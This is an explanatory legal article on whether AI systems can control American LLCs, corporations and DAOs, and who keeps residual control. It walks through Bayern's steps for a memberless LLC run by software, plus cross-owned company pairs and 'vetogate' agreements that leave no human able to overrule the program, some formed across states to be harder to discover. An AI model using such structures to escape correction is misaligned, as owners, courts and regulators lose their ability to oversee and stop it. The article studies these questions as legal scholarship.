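# Can AI systems legally control companies, and who then holds residual control?

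## What does it mean to control a company?

A company is an organisation that owns property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name. Humans have always filled two roles in companies. Some own the company and some decide what it does, though in a small business the same person often does both. AI systems can now do much of the decision-making. They can set prices, order stock, answer customers and pay suppliers. Since the 2010s, legal scholars have argued about whether software could keep doing this in a company that no human owns. Most of that debate concerns the United States, where each state writes its own company law and one common type of company, the limited liability company (LLC), can set nearly all of its internal rules by private agreement.

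### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties under the law. It need not be conscious or have moral standing. In *Autonomous Organizations*, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern limits the term to the basic abilities of private law: making contracts, owning property, suing and being sued, and employing others or being employed. He treats free speech and other constitutional rights separately. A company gains the basic abilities by registering. In Delaware, the most popular American state for forming companies, someone files a short certificate with the Secretary of State. Under the Delaware Code, the new LLC is then a "separate legal entity" until the certificate is cancelled.

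A company is legally separate from the people who run it, even when one person does everything. *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (Watson, 2021) discusses the 1897 English case *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, in which Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "a different person altogether" from its founders, even if the same people manage the same business as before and take the same profits. The paper also uses an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari: if every Peugeot car were scrapped, every manager dismissed and every share sold, Peugeot would still exist and could still borrow money to start again.

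Watson concludes from this history that handing business corporations to software would be a smaller step than it looks. On Watson's account, they have been becoming more separate from human beings for over three hundred years, since by the end of the seventeenth century the board of the English East India Company had to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. The history supports the idea that a company can have interests of its own. It supports the step to software less well, because the board members were people whom shareholders could replace and courts could punish.

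### Corporations and LLCs

A corporation's shareholders own it and elect its board of directors. The board directs the business, and officers such as the chief executive run it day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching note on the statute, stresses that full power over management lies with the board, not the stockholders. A shareholder cannot, for example, order the company to lower its prices. But shareholders can remove directors by majority vote, normally without giving a reason, and elect others.

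An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and it needs no board. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members run the business themselves unless they agree otherwise, with votes in proportion to their shares of the profits. They can instead have a manager run it, who may be a member or an outsider. They set these terms in a contract called the operating agreement. Members and managers must each be a "person", but they don't have to be human. The Delaware Code's definition of "person" includes partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and other LLCs, but it doesn't mention software.

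Few of an LLC's internal rules are compulsory. The Delaware Code commits the state to giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, and an operating agreement may abolish fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that someone who runs another's affairs would ordinarily owe. Only the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing has to stay. This is why nearly every American proposal for putting software in charge of a company starts from the LLC. But the way an agreement is drafted can restrict who may make decisions. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's commentary on *Obeid v. Hogan*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that an LLC that had copied a corporation's board structure into its agreement had also taken on a corporation's limits on passing core decisions to outsiders.

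Corporations and LLCs both attract investors by offering limited liability, which means that only the company owes its debts. If a tenant wins a judgment against an LLC that owns a block of flats, the tenant collects from the LLC, and if the LLC runs out of money, the tenant bears the loss. The Delaware Code protects an LLC's members and managers, but only against liability that arises "solely" from holding that position, so a manager who personally defrauds a customer can still owe damages. Courts also make a rarer exception, called veil piercing, in which they hold the owners liable for the company's debts. They typically do so where owners have treated the company's bank account as their own, left the company with too little money for the risks it ran, or used it to commit fraud. Veil piercing helps a creditor only if the company has an owner with assets to collect.

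### Why one state's law matters everywhere

A company formed in Delaware can do business in Ohio, and most large ones do business in every state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed applies to its governance wherever it operates. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the rule to the 1860s and counts two million entities in Delaware, including 67 percent of the Fortune 500, most of which have their headquarters elsewhere. The Delaware Code applies the same rule to LLCs formed outside Delaware. The law of an LLC's home state or country governs its internal affairs and its members' liability, and Delaware may not refuse to register the LLC because that law differs from its own. So if a single state allowed companies with no human members, those companies could in principle operate across the country.

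How far that would go in practice is uncertain. *Dormancy and Delaware* says the doctrine has shrunk over time to cover only governance in a narrow sense, while other bodies of law now protect employees and creditors. Courts once treated it as a bar on hearing such disputes at all and now treat it as a presumption about which law to apply. The Supreme Court has never made it a constitutional rule, and the note argues that a 2023 decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, gives states more room to regulate across their borders. The legal basis is weaker still abroad. Burri points out in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that countries recognise one another's company forms because they know what those forms are for, and an LLC that exists to house a piece of software would be less familiar.

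### Why software is not an agent in law

Engineers call an AI system that carries out tasks by itself an agent, but lawyers use the word more narrowly. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can bind the principal to contracts with outsiders. A typical example is an employee who orders supplies for a shop.

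Both the principal and the agent must be persons because agency consists of legal duties that each must be able to owe. The agent owes the principal loyalty, for example, and each can sue the other. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* finds that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law on which judges often rely, classes computer programs with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities" of whoever uses them. When a shop's software orders candles, the law treats the order as the shop's, much as if the owner had typed it.

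The *Restatement* qualifies this with the words "at present". Powell uses that qualification to argue that its drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed instructions, and that systems able to handle unforeseen events should count as persons. This is an argument for changing the law. Until a court or legislature accepts it, an AI cannot be the manager of a Delaware LLC in the statutory sense, because a manager must be a person, and talk of an AI "managing" such a company is shorthand.

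Saying that an AI system controls a company can mean two things. A human or a company may hold the title of manager and let software make the choices. Or the operating agreement may treat the software's output as the company's own act. Bayern developed this second technique, and Burri, Bayern and four co-authors then examined it under American, German, Swiss and British law. Bayern's simplest example is an electricity meter that sends its reading to a computer, which issues a binding bill without human review. The software doesn't need to be intelligent. Bayern requires only that the system have a verifiable physical state, meaning one that a court could later establish as a fact.

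### Advising, deciding and owning

Debates about AI and companies confuse three different claims. The first is that an AI advises a human manager, such as by forecasting demand so the manager can set the price. The second is that an AI makes the decisions, as in the AI-run shop Andon Market. The third is that an AI has legal rights, so it would own the shop or the money in the till.

The law cannot easily detect when an AI system has gone from advising a company's manager to deciding for them. Burri worries that AI systems could prove so useful that the humans above them grow complacent and effectively leave the software in charge. The company's papers would still name a human manager, and that manager would still approve each proposal, but they might never reject one, or might no longer be able to tell when they should.

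The law separates deciding from owning more firmly, but Bayern argues that this distinction matters less than most lawyers assume. A robot cannot buy a house today because the title cannot be in its name. But if an LLC's operating agreement makes the robot's choices the LLC's choices, the robot can in effect buy the house through the LLC, rent it out, sue the tenant and sell it. Bayern describes the software as "inhabiting" the company.

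So an AI that makes a company's decisions can have much of the practical benefit of legal rights without holding any. But the rights belong to the company, and the AI benefits from them only while the company exists and its rules assign decisions to the software. The Delaware legislature has also reserved the power to alter or repeal the whole LLC statute, for existing companies as well as new ones. An AI with rights of its own would be less exposed to changes in company law. The most important claim for the control of companies is therefore the middle one, that an AI makes the decisions, and it can be true under very different patterns of ownership.

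### Three arrangements

Suppose Ana forms an LLC, the LLC buys a house to rent out, and software chooses the tenants, sets the rent and pays the plumber. Ownership of the LLC could take three forms.

In Arrangement A, Ana owns the LLC on paper, either as its only member or through a company that is its only member. The software manages the LLC and makes its decisions. This fits easily within the statute because the software is a tool that a person uses.

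In **Arrangement B**, Ana has gone and there are two LLCs. The first owns the house and the second owns a repair business. Each is the only member of the other, which is called cross-ownership. Because an LLC counts as a person, each company has a member on paper, but the chain of ownership runs in a circle and never reaches a human. Software decides for both companies, including when one acts as the other's owner.

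In **Arrangement C**, Ana, the last member, has left and nobody has replaced her, so the LLC has no owner on paper. The software keeps renting out the house as the operating agreement directs. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC without members dissolves by default unless a new member joins within 90 days or "such other period" as the agreement sets.

Lawyers agree that A is possible but disagree about B and C. Burri concedes that most techniques for placing software in a company make creative use of rules meant for temporary phases in a company's life, such as the period allowed for winding it up.

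### Running a company and overruling whoever runs it

The software runs the company in all three arrangements, but who can overrule the software differs from one to another. Even within A, it depends on the detailed terms.

By default Ana, as sole member, can overrule the software by amending the operating agreement or dissolving the company. In an LLC with several members, dissolution requires the agreement of members who hold more than two-thirds of the profits. But Ana may have agreed to give up these powers. An operating agreement can leave a member with no vote on anything, or make every amendment depend on an outsider's consent. A member or manager can also delegate management powers irrevocably. Because the statute refers to delegation to "persons", the recipient would have to be something like a management company that operates the software, but the effect on Ana would be much the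 same. She would still own the company on paper and receive its profits, but she might have no right to change the rent.

An LLC whose owner can dismiss the software looks the same from outside as one whose owner cannot. Both have the same member, software and rent. The difference becomes visible only when the software does something Ana dislikes.

Under cross-ownership, the repair company can overrule the house company's software, but software also makes the repair company's decisions. If the same program runs both companies, it controls the power to overrule its own decisions. In a company with no members, nobody holds an owner's powers. A court can dissolve an LLC when it is no longer "reasonably practicable" to carry on the business as the operating agreement provides, but only a member or manager, or someone acting for one, may ask for that, and this company has no members.

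Someone with no formal authority over a company may still be able to step in. Burri observes that programmers might be the only people with real influence over the AI system, and through it over the company, yet company law barely covers them. Whoever pays for the servers is in a similar position. Economists use the term "residual control" for the right or power to decide whatever contract and law leave open. The person who holds it need not be the owner on paper or whoever runs the business. A programmer with the password to Ana's rental software can change the rent even if Ana has given up her right to do so.

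## Can an American LLC be left with no human members?

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed putting a program in charge of an LLC and then removing the LLC's last human member. Bayern observed that Bitcoin, a digital currency that needs no bank, lets a program take payments and pay its own bills without an account in anyone's name. A program that ran a network of vending machines could therefore pay people to install and restock them, but it could not own the machines because it was not a legal person. An LLC is a legal person, so it could own them.

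An LLC can lose its last member by accident. In Bayern's example, a company holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member, and when that parent dies too, the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. For up to thirty days, the company has no members but still owns the family's property. Legislatures expected gaps like this and wrote rules for them. Bayern asked whether the law requires such a gap to end.

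### How an agreement can adopt a program's decisions

The technique rests on the premise that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms", as Bayern (2016) puts it in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. This means that the two have the same structure, because each specifies what happens when certain conditions hold. If a landlord and tenant can agree that the rent rises by 3 percent each January, they can also agree that it rises by whatever figure a certain program prints each January. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this premise the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

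Businesses already use agreements that defer to formulas in small ways. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points to owners whose pay depends on formulas so complex that no human understands the details. If the operating agreement adopts the formula, a court will enforce the result. The court needs proof of the program's output, which is why Bayern requires a verifiable state, but it does not need to know how the program produced that output. An agreement could in principle tie a company's decisions to the height of a river at noon, as long as someone kept a reliable record of the gauge.

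Bayern extends the principle from a single payment to everything a company does. This does not make the software a manager in the statutory sense, and his technique needs no such appointment. His examples use an LLC run by its members, which has no managers, and the sole member settles in advance how the company will act. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, instead links the appointment of an AI as manager to a grant of legal personhood, and would allow such appointments only in private firms that are not corporations.

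### An escrow company in four steps

Suppose Ana, the landlord in the earlier example, has also written an escrow program for sales of website addresses. An escrow service holds a buyer's money until the seller has delivered. A buyer sends $2,000, and the program watches the public register until the address has moved to the buyer. It then pays the seller $1,980 and keeps $20. If the address hasn't moved after ten days, it refunds the buyer. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, mentions an algorithmic escrow agent as a system that existing technology could run, and sets out four steps for placing a system in a company of its own.

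1. Ana forms an LLC by filing the usual papers with the state, and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines. When the program releases $1,980, the company has paid the seller. The agreement can add conditions, such as a ceiling on the size of any one sale.
3. She transfers the program's equipment and intellectual property to the LLC, which here means a server and the copyright in the code. If she kept the copyright, she could forbid the company to run its own program, and so would have a hold over it whatever the operating agreement provided.
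4. She leaves, or in the language of the statutes "dissociates". The company now has no members. It still holds buyers' money and still owes duties under its contracts, and the program still decides what it does.

Leaving does not automatically end Ana's claim to the profits. Under the default rule in the uniform act on LLCs, which many states have adopted, a company's distributions go in equal shares to its members and dissociated members. Bayern notes that the operating agreement can override this rule, and a founder who wanted the company to keep its earnings would need an agreement that does.

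The company also remains subject to ordinary law. The state can regulate it or move to dissolve it, and customers can sue it. Lawsuits are a problem if a simple program runs the company, because a defendant that never answers loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer before leaving, with authority only to respond to claims against the company.

Lawyers accept that one person can form an LLC and that an LLC can own a server and a copyright. They disagree a great deal about Ana's departure and a little about the agreement to follow software.

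### Whether the agreement is too vague to enforce

A court will not enforce a contract whose terms are too indefinite to show what anyone promised. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts which defer to algorithms may fail on this ground. Bayern accepts that someone could raise the same objection to his operating agreement, though Scholz was not writing about his technique. He replies that courts enforce far more indefinite agreements without controversy, and that a founder can make the terms as definite as necessary.

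For Ana's escrow company this is surely enough. She can attach the code to the agreement, and if a buyer says the company should have refunded the money, an expert can run the code on the same facts. A company that follows a general-purpose AI model is a harder case. Nobody can tell from the agreement what the model will do, and the model's developer may replace it with a new version that behaves differently. Still, nobody can tell from an ordinary operating agreement what a human manager will decide either. The drafter's main difficulty would be specifying which model the company must follow and who may change it.

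### What the statutes provide when the last member leaves

LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members, usually after a grace period. If that rule is mandatory, Ana's company will be dissolved within a few months.

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), which the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to adopt. Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". But many of RULLCA's rules are defaults that an operating agreement can override, and a separate section lists the rules that no agreement may change. Bayern found that this list protects a member's right to ask a court for dissolution because of fraud, oppression or illegality, but does not include the 90-day rule.

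In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that this might be an oversight, but the official comment to the 2013 version of the act makes that unlikely. Bayern later reported that the comment treats every ground for dissolution in the relevant section as a default rule, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. So in a state that follows RULLCA, Ana's operating agreement could apparently provide that the company never dissolves for lack of members.

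A New York LLC dissolves when it has no members, subject to an exception that lasts "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Delaware's 90-day rule also lets the agreement set another period.

| Statute | Default rule once the last member has gone | What the operating agreement can change |
|---|---|---|
| RULLCA | Dissolution after 90 consecutive days without a member | Apparently the whole rule |
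| New York | A grace period of 180 days | The length of the period |
| Delaware | 90 days for a new member to join | The length of the period |
| Virginia | No fixed time limit for finding a new member | There is no default limit to change |

A lawyer who drafted Ana's agreement in New York or Delaware would have to choose an enormous period, perhaps a thousand years, and the words quoted above set no maximum. But a period for replacing a member suggests that someone is supposed to find a replacement, and a sceptical judge could hold that a thousand years does not meet that purpose. The same judge would have weaker grounds for objecting under RULLCA, because the drafters marked the entire rule as optional. Bayern's argument is therefore stronger in some states than in others. The general claim that "American law" allows such companies tends to obscure this difference.

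LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's claim "questionable" under both the New York statute and the uniform act. Bayern and colleagues also write that state LLC statutes "often do not permit or envision" an independent entity of this kind, but then set out steps that might still produce one.

### Scherer's case from definition and structure

The most sustained criticism comes from Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who first made it in a series of blog posts in 2017. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) considers what the statutes assume about LLCs in general, beyond their dissolution rules. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". He infers that a company with no members has stopped being an LLC, whatever its operating agreement provides.

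Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York's dissolution rule keeps a memberless LLC alive for 180 days. If the definition does not end the company on the first day, it cannot settle how long the company may last without members. Bayern adds that the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. This seems right, but the definition could still count as evidence of what New York's legislators thought an LLC was, and a court already doubtful about memberless LLCs might use it that way.

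Scherer also relies on how the statutes describe management. New York vests the management of an LLC in its members, and RULLCA classifies every LLC as either member-managed or manager-managed. On Scherer's reading, somebody must fill one of those roles. Bayern points out that RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so an LLC with neither members nor managers counts as member-managed.

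That reply shows that Ana's company would have a label, but not where the program's authority would come from once Ana has left. To explain that, Bayern needs the operating agreement to stay in force without the only person who made it. Minnesota's statute gives him some support, since it recognises that an LLC can have an operating agreement before it has any members. But it is easier to accept an agreement that exists before the first member joins than one that continues after the last member leaves.

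Scherer also makes a weaker argument from New York's statute, which refers to a manager as "him or her". He calls this a "legislative Freudian slip" showing that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. Bayern replies that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and that legislators are careless with pronouns. An Illinois statute, for example, uses the phrase "his or her principal" for a corporate applicant.

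Bayern's best evidence against the structural argument is that several legislatures have deliberately allowed LLCs without members. Lawyers sometimes form a "shelf company," an LLC that stays unused until a client wants one. Virginia lets an LLC come into existence with no members, and North Carolina dropped its requirement of at least one initial member. RULLCA's drafters debated shelf companies at length and decided to provide for them. Bayern concedes that a shelf company is different from one doing business under a program's direction. The examples refute the claim that a memberless LLC is impossible under American law. They are weaker evidence that such a company may trade indefinitely, since a shelf company exists in order to acquire a member.

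Scherer and Bayern also disagree about what dissolution would do. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision, *MacAffer v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, for the view that dissolution means a company's "utter extinction". Bayern notes that New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year and held that the company could still defend its right to exist. Under modern statutes, dissolution only starts the winding up, in which someone collects what the company is owed, pays its debts and distributes the rest. Winding up can take years, and people who are not members can carry it out. The company can sue and be sued throughout.

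So even if Ana lost the argument about the 90 days, her company would still exist on the ninety-first. Bayern suggests that software might then direct the winding up. That job is much narrower than running a business. The program could refund the buyers whose money it held and pay the last server bill, but it would have no good reason to take on new sales.

### Whether a court would call the result absurd

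Courts sometimes depart from the literal words of a statute when those words lead to an absurd result. Scherer expects them to do so here. His premise, as Bayern presents it, is that law exists to order human affairs, so legislators who wrote flexible rules for businesses cannot have meant to let software run a company with no human members.

Bayern says he would happily give up a literal reading of the text if it produced bad results, but he asks what the bad result would be and how the question would reach a judge in the first place.

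His example is an LLC that buys a house for $350,000 on a robot's decision. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot has been making the LLC's decisions. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong. If the seller sued instead, a court would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and also keeps the $350,000. An online service run this way might complete millions of transactions before anyone objected. No one might ever object, since an LLC does not have to show anyone its operating agreement before it buys property.

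These are good reasons for a court not to reverse old transactions, but weaker reasons for it to accept that the company still exists. A judge could let the company's purchase of the house stand and still hold that the company had dissolved, so that somebody had to sell the house and pay the company's debts. The challenger could also be someone other than an offended neighbour, such as a customer whom Ana's escrow company had sued over an unpaid fee. That customer would have an obvious incentive to argue that nobody had authority to bring the case.

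Bayern's second reply is that Scherer needs to explain why it is absurd to combine memberless companies with algorithmic decision-making when neither is absurd alone. Statutes already provide for companies without members, and algorithms already accept orders and raise salaries without a human reviewing each decision. Bayern adds that lawyers once regarded the single-owner company in much the same way. A writer in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1938 could find almost no express authority for one in the incorporation statutes, and such companies are now routine. Legislators have meanwhile been moving towards allowing software a role in company governance. Vermont passed a law for LLCs whose governance may run "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

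The history of the one-owner company shows that courts can accept a form legislators did not plan. But unlike a memberless company, a one-owner company still has someone with a reason to watch it and the legal power to change its course. Bayern would answer that regulators and courts can still act against a memberless company from outside, and that the law should address any harm such companies do. Much of the dispute about absurdity depends on whether outside supervision is enough, which the LLC statutes do not address.

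### Two companies that own each other

If a court insists that an LLC have members, Bayern's fallback is the cross-ownership described earlier. Ana forms two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that defers to the program. She has A admit B as a member and B admit A, then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never begins.

A rule in corporate law stops this from working well for corporations. Suppose corporations X and Y each own most of the shares in the other. X's directors decide how X votes its shares in Y, so they choose Y's directors. Y's directors can then vote Y's shares in X to keep X's directors in office. The remaining shareholders could never remove any of the directors. Delaware's corporation statute prevents this by not counting the votes of Y's shares in X if X holds a majority of the voting shares in Y. The Model Business Corporation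 Act, another template for state legislation, has a similar rule.

Bayern finds no such rule in the typical LLC statute. He explains that legislators wrote the corporate rule to stop the boards of public companies from protecting themselves against takeovers, whereas LLCs mostly operate outside public markets. Even if a state extended the voting rule to LLCs, the arrangement would probably survive, because the operating agreements of A and B already commit them to follow the program, so neither has to vote.

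Critics who reject the zero-member LLC have mostly accepted that this version could work. LoPucki accepts that the steps can put an algorithm in control of companies under the New York and uniform statutes, and calls the resulting pair a "dyad". Scherer likewise argues that a single memberless LLC would fail but recognises cross-ownership as a loophole. Bayern quotes Scherer's admission that he saw no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

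Cross-ownership is the less controversial of the two, which is a little odd, because a judge who believes that every company needs a human behind it could object equally to both. But a court that wanted to end Ana's single company could cite the text of a rule about companies without members, while a court that wanted to end the pair would have to find another ground.

If B missed its annual fees and the state eventually ended B's existence, A would lose its only member, and the period for memberless companies would start to run against A. Ana could reduce this risk by linking three or four companies instead of two. Bayern also notes that the founder might form them in different states, which would make the arrangement harder for an outsider to discover and for any one court to deal with.

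### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern's other fallback keeps humans as members but makes it practically impossible for them to do anything. An operating agreement can contain "vetogates", a term he borrows from the study of legislatures, where it means a point at which opponents can block a bill.

In his most elaborate example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random from around the world and each paid a small amount to join. Any new business decision or amendment to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members. Twenty members receive a second payment for promising to vote against everything. At most 980 members can therefore agree, so the operating agreement can never change, and the program carries on as before.

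A real founder would not need so many people. Four friends could remain as members, require unanimity for any interference with the program, and promise one another not to interfere. Even a sole member can be powerless under RULLCA, because an operating agreement can bar amendments to itself unless a condition is met that nobody is likely to meet. Without such a term, Ana could remain as an inactive sole member, but the program would run the company only as long as she allowed it.

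The arrangement's weak point is that a member could ask a court to dissolve the company. Many LLC statutes allow this when the members are hopelessly deadlocked. Bayern thinks this remedy would rarely threaten the arrangement, because judges in Delaware and New York use it sparingly. A New York appeals court has held that it applies only if the company can no longer "effectively operate under the operating agreement". Ana's escrow service would still be operating as its agreement provides, even if its members were deadlocked.

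But the members could not reliably waive this right. RULLCA does not let an operating agreement change the rule on dissolution by a court, so a judge might well ignore a private promise never to ask for it. A member who discovered that the program was breaking the law would also have a much stronger case than one who complained of deadlock. The members lose everyday control under this arrangement but keep a limited way to go to court, which nobody has in the zero-member version.

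Bayern uses these arrangements to challenge anyone who objects only to the zero-member LLC. He asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. In day-to-day business, the two hardly differ. But a legislature that agreed with him could as easily restrict both as permit both, and he says that state legislatures could repeal the rules he relies on.

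### Which steps are settled

Bayern's 2019 defence of the technique cites no judgment on a memberless LLC run by software. It argues from statutory wording and from cases about other matters, such as deadlocked companies and the effect of statutory definitions. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* likewise treats cross-ownership as something courts had yet to uphold. Even so, in 2023 Daniel Gervais and John Nay published an article in *Science* that built on Bayern's reading and brought the idea of AI-controlled companies to scientists as well as lawyers.

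Ana can clearly form an LLC alone, transfer the program and its copyright to it, and make particular rights and duties depend on what the program does. It is fairly clear that the operating agreement can let the program make all of the company's decisions while she remains a member, provided a court can establish what the program decided. Whether the company may continue indefinitely after she leaves is contested everywhere. Her chances are better in a state that follows RULLCA, where the 90-day rule appears to be optional, than in New York or Delaware, where the statutes let the agreement set the length of the period. Cross-ownership has wider support among commentators, including some who think the single memberless company would fail, but it also depends on their reading of the statutes.

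Because of the internal affairs doctrine, Bayern needs only one state to agree with him. Delaware could also settle the question for itself by statute, though the 2026 draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company gives the company one member.

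## Which other legal forms could software control?

The case for an LLC with no members rests on American LLC statutes having few mandatory rules. Corporations, partnerships and foundations have more, and many of those rules require a human somewhere in the structure. That person's role matters a great deal, because a director can refuse to follow the software, while a registered contact might do nothing but forward letters.

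### Corporations and their human directors

A Delaware corporation needs only one director, who must be human, but its stockholders can be companies. The Delaware Code allows the certificate of incorporation to transfer the board's powers, but only to a "person or persons", so a founder cannot use the certificate to give those powers to software.

The single human director could still let software do nearly everything. Suppose Ana puts her rental house into a Delaware corporation and makes herself its only director. Each Monday the software recommends rents and repairs, and she approves the list by email. She doesn't need to hold a meeting, because Delaware lets directors act by unanimous electronic consent. She can also consent in advance to an action that takes effect when some event happens, up to 60 days later. In January, for example, she could agree to raise the rent if the software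 reports strong demand in February, and she could revoke her consent any time before it takes effect.

If the software's advice turned out badly, Ana would want to show that she had been entitled to rely on it. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen outside experts. The provision describes an expert as a "person", which software is not. A court might treat the software's output as a company record, or treat the firm that supplied the software as the expert, but neither reading is secure. The second would also require Ana to have reasonable grounds for trusting the supplier's competence, which she would lack if she had never checked how earlier recommendations turned out.

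In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue from Australian, British and Delaware authorities that directors must keep themselves informed and maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. They infer that a responsible director could not approve an AI agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. They are also proposing a technical system that would do this, so a strict reading of the duty favours their proposal. But Delaware courts have recognised a duty of oversight since the 1990s, and a director who had no way to stop the software would have difficulty arguing that she had met it.

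The United Kingdom has looser formal requirements. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs only one human director, and its other directors can be companies. The Act's official notes confirm that one company cannot be another's sole director. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but by August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for limited purposes. If the last human director leaves, the government can order the company to appoint another within one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence. Since November 2025, directors have also had to verify their identity, but an unverified director's acts for the company remain valid.

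British directors must exercise independent judgment, which seems to bar them from approving whatever software proposes unless one of two exceptions applies. A director may follow an agreement in which the company has properly restricted its directors' future discretion, and may act in any way the company's constitution authorises. A founder could therefore write into the constitution that the directors will follow the program. The separate duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence has no such exception. A director who approved a ruinous purchase on the program's advice would still have to explain why a reasonably diligent person would have done the same.

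So the human-director rules ensure that there is somebody who could have refused a decision, and whom the company can sue for not refusing, but they do not ensure that a human makes the decisions.

### What happened to a DAO with no company form

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes at least some of its decisions through software on a blockchain. Members typically hold digital tokens that give them votes. Programs called smart contracts carry out the results automatically, for example by paying money from a common fund.

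Many DAOs never registered as any kind of company. An American court dealt with one of them in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*. A company called bZeroX had run an online platform for trading with borrowed money, and in 2021 its founders handed control to a DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, they hoped this would put the platform out of regulators' reach. The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022 and delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum.

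Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose that plaintiffs can sue under its own name. He also ordered the CFTC to serve the two founders, who held tokens. The DAO never defended itself, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down the website. Without a defense, the judgment is weak precedent on the harder legal questions, but it does show that a group cannot avoid a lawsuit merely by running on software.

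Users who lost money in a hack of the same platform sued separately, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In 2023 another federal judge in California let them proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts.

In both cases the court found a legal category by looking for the people behind the software. Associations and partnerships consist of persons, so neither would fit a program that ran on its own with no token holders. Such a program would have no legal personality, and a plaintiff would have to pursue whoever built or launched it.

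### Statutes written for DAOs

Vermont became the first American state to offer DAOs a company form in 2018, when it passed a law on LLCs governed through a blockchain. Such a company is still an LLC, so the usual questions about LLCs without members apply to it. Tennessee followed in 2022 with a form that smart contracts can manage. At least one member must sign its founding papers, but that member could apparently be another company, because Tennessee's business code counts entities as persons. Utah created a separate legal entity for DAOs in 2023 instead of adapting the LLC.

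Wyoming's original 2021 law recognised "algorithmically managed" DAOs as a separate category. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished that category and requires a DAO's founding papers to state how far the members will manage it by algorithm. The extent of algorithmic management may vary, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*. Wyoming now vests management in the members, or in the members together with smart contracts, so smart contracts can no longer manage a DAO alone. Every smart contract must also be modifiable.

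The same amendments introduced the clearest requirement of human control in any of these state laws. A Wyoming DAO dissolves if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". It also dissolves if all its members withdraw, or if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. Any interested party may ask a court to enforce these rules, whereas Delaware leaves such requests to an LLC's members and managers.

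The dissolution provision does not define control. If ten thousand people hold equal votes, arguably none of them controls the DAO, so under a literal reading the law could dissolve the widely shared organisations it was meant to attract. Under a looser reading, control by the members as a group would be enough, and a DAO would survive even if the humans holding the votes never used them.

Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* (2022) has a checkbox for DAOs that no human controls any longer, but someone the company has authorised must sign the form, and a DAO that software had taken over might have nobody to sign it. Wyoming does require every DAO to keep a registered agent in the state. This gives regulators and plaintiffs an address, but the agent need not have any say in what the DAO does.

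Nonprofit DAOs in Wyoming can use a different form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It lasts indefinitely by default, but it can be dissolved if it falls below 100 members and does not qualify as an ordinary nonprofit association.

### The Marshall Islands and the Bahamas

The Marshall Islands still allows a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", an option that Wyoming dropped. Under the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022), a DAO is a type of LLC. If it is algorithmically managed, management belongs to the smart contract unless the founding papers provide otherwise. The DAO must have at least one member. Members owe no fiduciary duties by default, only good faith and fair dealing.

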